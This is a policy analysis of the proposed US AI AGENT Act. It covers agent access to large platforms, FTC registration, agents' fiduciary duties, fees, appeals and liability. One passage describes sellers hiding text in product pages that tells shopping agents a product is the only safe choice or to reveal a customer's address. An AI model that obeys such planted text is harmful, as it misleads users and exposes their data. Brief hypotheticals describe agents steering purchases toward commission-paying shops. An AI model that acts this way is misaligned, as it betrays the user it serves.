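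Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act for comment on 29 June 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. Its name stands for Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer. The official record lists no co-sponsors and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee, where it appears to have stayed (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

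According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Senator Mark Warner cited a July intrusion by AI agents into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The firm's description of the introduced bill matches the main provisions of the June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The clause-by-clause details come from that draft, and some may have changed before introduction.

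The idea is older than AI agents. In 2019 Warner and two other senators proposed the ACCESS Act, which would have required platforms with more than 100 million monthly US users to build interfaces for moving personal data to another service (Kern, *Social Media Sites Pushed on Data Portability in Bipartisan Bill*). Congress never passed it. The new bill lowers the threshold to 50 million and would let an agent act in a customer's account as well as copy data from it.

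### Which platforms and agents the bill covers

The draft applies to consumer services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The service may be a shop, a social network, a financial service or an AI chatbot. Amazon's store would almost certainly qualify, and a bank as large as JPMorgan might, but most of the shops an agent could compare would not qualify. The draft doesn't define "customers", so it is unclear how to count people who read a site without an account.

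A customer of a covered platform could appoint one or more agents to shop, post and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". An agent would get no more access than the customer has. The company behind the agent, or anyone who builds one for their own use, would first have to register with the FTC. Hobbyists could therefore get access for their own agents, which they cannot do under the EU's banking rules. Registering might take little more than a signed declaration, because the FTC could accept self-attestation.

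The FTC, or an independent certification body it recognises, would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't make clear whether the agent may operate in the meantime. Allowing it to could give a dishonest developer six months of access before anyone checks, but making it wait could keep an honest start-up's product off the sites its customers use most for just as long.

The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office says registration is meant to keep out apps like the quiz that collected Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica. But Facebook knew who had made that quiz, so the draft bill's limits on data use would have been more useful than registration. Those limits forbid an agent to use a customer's data for advertising, profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose.

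### What an agent would owe its user

The draft gives agents duties like those of a lawyer or a trustee:

- An agent must not benefit at its user's expense, cause harm that someone could reasonably foresee, or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations.
- It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must record its actions as they happen and show the user those records on request.
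- It must not hand its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.

A company could not remove these duties through its terms of service, even if users agreed.

Loyalty matters most when someone other than the user pays the agent's maker. Warner's office suggests that makers could earn money from subscriptions, advertising that doesn't track users, or sales commissions. Suppose one shop sells a keyboard for $80 and pays the agent's maker a 5% commission, while another sells the same keyboard for $74 and pays nothing. If the agent picks the first shop, its maker gains $4 and the user pays $6 more. That would clearly breach the agent's duty of loyalty, but the case would be much less clear if the cheaper keyboard took a week longer to arrive.

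The required records would show which keyboard the agent bought, but not necessarily why. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) points out that reliable explanations of an agent's reasoning are not yet available, and that an honest mistake about a user's preferences may look like self-dealing. The FTC might do better to test agents from outside. It could give an agent several hundred similar shopping tasks and check whether the agent favours shops that pay commission when a better offer exists.

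Penalties could be large because the draft treats each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum penalty for breaking an FTC rule is a little over $50,000 per violation, so a breach that affected 1,000 users could in theory cost more than $50 million.

### Volume limits, fees and the platform's own agent

A platform could set reasonable thresholds for the frequency, volume and type of agents' requests, and charge for use above them. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. Fees and limits would have to be "reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity, and risk" of providing access. The platform would have to publish them and give reasonable notice of changes, and an agent's maker could ask the FTC to review the fees and limits.

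Under a rule like this, Reddit would have had to relate Apollo's $20 million bill to what Apollo's traffic cost it. But the word "cost" could lead to disputes, because the draft doesn't rule out counting the advertising revenue a platform loses when an agent does the shopping. "Risk" is even vaguer, since a platform that considers all outside agents dangerous could try to charge all of them for it.

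A platform with its own agent would have to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent interface. It would break the law by changing its interface or terms with the purpose, or the substantial effect, of unreasonably undermining their access. Because a substantial effect would be enough, the FTC would not have to prove what the platform's managers intended.

Equivalence is harder to measure than to require. Amazon's agent might have access to ten years of a customer's purchases, while a start-up's agent has only the data the interface returns. Davis Wright Tremaine expects disputes over technical parity. The draft also sets no figures for speed or uptime, whereas EU banks must make their interfaces perform as well as their own online service and publish performance figures. The draft doesn't let agents use the customer's ordinary pages when the interface fails.

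### One shopping agent, from registration to appeal

Suppose a start-up has an agent that watches prices and buys when they fall. The steps below follow the draft, but the numbers and the dispute are invented.

1. The start-up registers with the FTC and declares that its agent meets the duties.
2. A customer authorises the agent to buy one keyboard from a large online shop for at most $80. The shop checks the registration and the customer's permission, perhaps with the kind of signed credentials that engineers are now developing.
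3. The shop allows 500 free requests per customer per day and charges $1 for every 10,000 above that. The agent checks the price once a minute, or 1,440 times a day. With 20,000 customers, the start-up makes 18.8 million extra requests and owes $1,880 a day. It switches to one check every three minutes, which makes 480 a day and costs nothing.
4. The shop discovers that the start-up keeps customers' access tokens for 30 days, while its published security standard allows one day. It blocks the agent at once, tells the start-up why and sends the FTC a report, which becomes public after the removal of sensitive details.
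5. The start-up has 14 days to comply, a period that the draft puts in brackets as provisional. It fixes the problem on the fourth day. The shop then demands an outside security audit, which would take six weeks.
6. The start-up appeals to the FTC. It argues that the filed standard doesn't mention an audit and that the shop's own agent has never had one.

The FTC could restore access if it found the denial arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the shop had submitted. The start-up has a good case, but the draft sets no deadline for a decision and gives the start-up no access while it waits. A start-up might run out of money during a six-month appeal that a large AI company could survive. A fixed deadline would help, as would limited access during an appeal when the alleged fault poses no immediate danger.

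The shop might also avoid this procedure. A separate clause lets a platform exclude an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", and the duties to report, explain and allow time for repairs apply only to denials under the security standards. A shop that called the start-up's conduct malicious could argue that it owed no explanation. The start-up could still complain to the FTC under the draft's general complaints procedure. (Read literally, the draft gives that right to the software agent, though the summary from Warner's office gives it to the company.)

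### The argument for a right to delegate

Pattison and colleagues base their case for access on three principles: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction. They defend delegation by arguing that a representative uses someone else's right and doesn't need a separate one. When a patient can't make a medical decision, for example, a relative may exercise the patient's authority, and a hospital that ignored the relative would be ignoring the patient. They also compare an agent to a browser, arguing that a site should no more refuse customers for using an agent than for their choice of browser.

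One objection is that sites often forbid customers to lend an account to a friend. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for access, while software would never have been a customer. That is true, but the company selling the software may profit from the site's work. The browser comparison also leaves out volume. A shop that offers free price checks expects people to get bored after a few, but an agent doesn't get bored. This is a good reason for volume limits like those in the draft, but a weaker reason to refuse an agent that makes 20 requests and buys something.

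Transparency would apply to both agents and platforms. Agents would identify themselves and show that a user had authorised them, without naming the user on sites a person could visit anonymously. Platforms would disclose what they block and why. Without that disclosure, a customer whose agent keeps failing can't tell whether the agent is bad or the site is slowing it down.

Proportional restriction means that a platform must point to a concrete risk, supported by past incidents or safety tests. The restriction must help reduce that risk, be the least restrictive way of doing so, and do more good than harm. Suppose a shop bans all agents because some might buy controlled substances for people who aren't allowed to have them. The ban would reduce the risk, but it wouldn't be the least restrictive option, since the shop could exclude agents from those products alone. The draft is easier on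 platforms because its security standards need only be "reasonably necessary" and it doesn't expressly require the least restrictive option.

One of Pattison's co-authors, Matt Boulos, is head of policy at Imbue, a company that makes tools for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in access. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (2025), Boulos argues that competition law can't solve the problem because firms across the industry routinely refuse access, including those with no monopoly. The bill would still allow many of these refusals. For example, Boulos objects that Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace messaging service, to restrict the AI search company Glean. The draft covers only very large consumer services, so it probably wouldn't help Glean.

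### Property and the duty to help competitors

At least for the largest platforms, the bill would overrule Amazon's position that businesses should decide for themselves whether to deal with shopping agents. Industry groups will probably oppose it. They opposed a related bill on online competition in June, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

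Existing competition law mostly supports Amazon. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival phone company complained that Verizon had given the rival poor access to its network. The Supreme Court held that competition law doesn't generally oblige a company to help its competitors. It worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges setting prices and terms. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where the owner of three ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth after years of cooperation. A shop that has never admitted outside agents has not ended any such cooperation.

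But *Trinko* limits what courts may order under competition law, not what Congress may require, and Congress had already made Verizon share its network through a 1996 law. Goodman mentions two other American precedents. The same 1996 law let customers keep their phone numbers when they changed companies, and a 1968 decision made telephone monopolies accept other firms' devices on their lines. These precedents show that access duties can work, but someone who dislikes Amazon's policy on agents can buy from another shop far more easily than a phone customer in 1968 could change networks.

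A platform might also claim that compulsory access takes its property without compensation. In 2021 the Supreme Court accepted that argument from California farms that had to admit union organisers, but it distinguished the farms from businesses open to the public. An online shop looks more like those businesses, at least for customers who already have accounts.

The court's worry about setting terms applies to the bill, because the FTC would have to decide what counts as a reasonable fee or an equivalent interface. The European Union has faced similar questions under its Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with other companies' products. Goodman notes that the act has been hard to enforce against Apple and Meta.

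### Advertising, scrapers and security

Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising can justify a ban on agents, because the law already lets people use ad blockers. But a user's right to block advertisements doesn't oblige a site to serve that user, and many sites turn away visitors with ad blockers. The bill would therefore give agents a stronger right than ad blockers have.

They also reply that the big platforms have themselves taken revenue from publishers by reproducing their content. That may be fair criticism of search engines and social networks, but it doesn't apply to retailers. They are more persuasive when they suggest new sources of income, such as licences and small payments from agents. The draft would be fairer to platforms if it specified whether a fee may include some compensation for lost advertising. A modest, published charge per purchase would probably do less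 damage than a ban or a long dispute over the meaning of "cost".

Disguised scrapers are a more practical worry. Registration would make it easier to find a company that misused its access, and Pattison and colleagues would let platforms keep out scrapers that collect training data. But the draft's restrictions protect "user data", meaning information linked to a particular person, so they don't cover a shop's prices and product descriptions. An agent company with a million customers, each reading 100 pages a day, could collect 100 million pages a day while every customer stayed within a modest limit. The agent's duties don't clearly forbid the company from turning those pages into its own product. Copyright or contract law might, and a platform could write usage rules against it, but the simplest solution would be to extend the ban on secondary use to everything an agent reads.

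Even honest agents can generate a lot of traffic. Pattison and colleagues have heard from platforms that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. The draft's thresholds and fees deal with this reasonably well.

An interface open to many companies also gives attackers another target, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The draft lets a platform immediately block an agent that breaks a security standard. It gives less protection to spaces meant for people. Pattison and colleagues accept that a support group may have good reason to exclude agents, but the draft gives users of a large social network a right to have agents manage their posts, with no exception for forums where members want to talk only to one another.

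### Unequal agents

Start-ups would be able to compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026). The bill would bring that closer by equalising access to platforms, but an agent built on a better model can still find better deals, and customers may pay more for it.

The limits on data could widen this gap among users. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the limits to push companies away from targeted advertising and towards subscriptions and flat fees. People who can't afford a good agent might use a free one that is slower or worse at bargaining. When two people want the last cheap seat on a flight, the one with the better agent will probably get it. Blocking all agents would avoid that unfairness, but wealthy people could still pay human assistants. Per-user request limits would help more,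 since they stop someone from winning simply by sending more requests.

### Mistakes and manipulation

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive one than expected. Suppose the user had $250 a night in mind and the agent books three nonrefundable nights at $900 a night, which comes to $1,950 more. The hotel received a valid booking, the platform passed it on correctly, and the user did ask for a hotel. The AI AGENT Act doesn't settle which of them, or the agent's maker, should bear the loss, or when an agent's action legally binds its user.

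The agent may have failed in its duty of care, but the draft gives the user no right to sue for that, though the user could complain to the FTC. Under the draft, a "pattern or practice" of violations counts against the agent's maker, so one bad booking might have no consequences. The draft also asks a group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent agents' mistakes and misuse from harming businesses and the government, but not consumers, which is odd in a consumer-protection bill.

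A rule could fill this gap by requiring an agent's maker to compensate a user quickly when an order broke a stated limit, such as a maximum price, much as EU banks refund unauthorised payments before settling who was at fault. It is harder to write a rule for vague instructions. If makers had to pay whenever a user was disappointed with a hotel, for example, that would encourage them to build agents that asked for confirmation too often to be useful.

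Other members of Congress are working on liability. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley promoted a planned bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A law about attacks might not help someone who overpaid for a hotel room. A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

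Sellers can also cause an agent's mistake, for example by hiding text in a product page that tells agents a keyboard is the only safe choice or instructs them to reveal the customer's address. The draft puts duties on agents and platforms but none on sellers who try to mislead agents, though stealing data would be illegal anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine finds it harder to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, since a seller who writes a clear product description is also trying to influence the agent. A ban on text that agents can read but customers can't see would at least cover the most obvious tricks.

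### Agents that stay in the browser

The bill would have agents use a separate interface. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it doesn't deal with an agent that controls the customer's own browser and acts as the customer. Perplexity's Comet works this way, and the Ninth Circuit has held that the shopper, not Perplexity, is probably the one using Amazon's computers.

Under the draft, a company must register before its agent uses the new interface. If the agent never uses it, the company may avoid registration, and perhaps the draft's duties too, because the draft defines covered agents as ones that act in a "transparent, documented" manner. The company would give up guaranteed access, and the platform could still try to block its agent. But if blocking is difficult and the interface is slow or expensive, the company may be better off keeping its agent in the browser.

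Congress could extend the duties of loyalty and care to every company that sells shopping agents, however those agents reach a site. That would protect users without forcing agents to use an interface that might not work well. The right of access could remain a reward for registering.

### Whether the FTC could do the work

The FTC would have 180 days after the bill became law to write rules for verifying agents, and a year to write the main regulations. It would also have to evaluate registrations, review fees, hear appeals and check compliance. Because people who build their own agents must register too, there could be a very large number of registrations. If 100,000 of these people registered, evaluating their registrations at two hours each would occupy about 110 people for a year.

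Platforms would have 120 days to give full documentation of their interfaces to the makers of competing agents, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would have 180 days to choose the technical standards. A platform might therefore finish documenting its interface two months before learning which standards to follow.

Certification bodies could take over much of the evaluation, and the FTC would presume that a certified agent met its duties unless someone showed otherwise. No single platform or agent company could own such a body or provide most of its funding. But three AI companies could each provide a third of it, which would give the body a strong reason to keep all three satisfied.

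The FTC's independence is another concern. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Goodman thinks the bill may assume more independence than the FTC now has, especially over registration. An administration could delay registration for a company it disliked or act slowly against a platform it favoured. Public denial reports would make favouritism easier to spot, but the draft doesn't require the FTC to publish reasons for its own decisions.

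Using the FTC's existing power to act against deception would be a narrower approach and might not need a new law. Pattison and colleagues note that courts have recently struck down major FTC rules, so the agency can't safely create a general right of access by itself. They argue that if a platform sells a subscription as full access and secretly slows down the subscriber's agent, the FTC could treat the failure to disclose this as misleading. The platform could respond by announcing that it blocks agents, so users would know about the restriction but still have no right to use an agent there.
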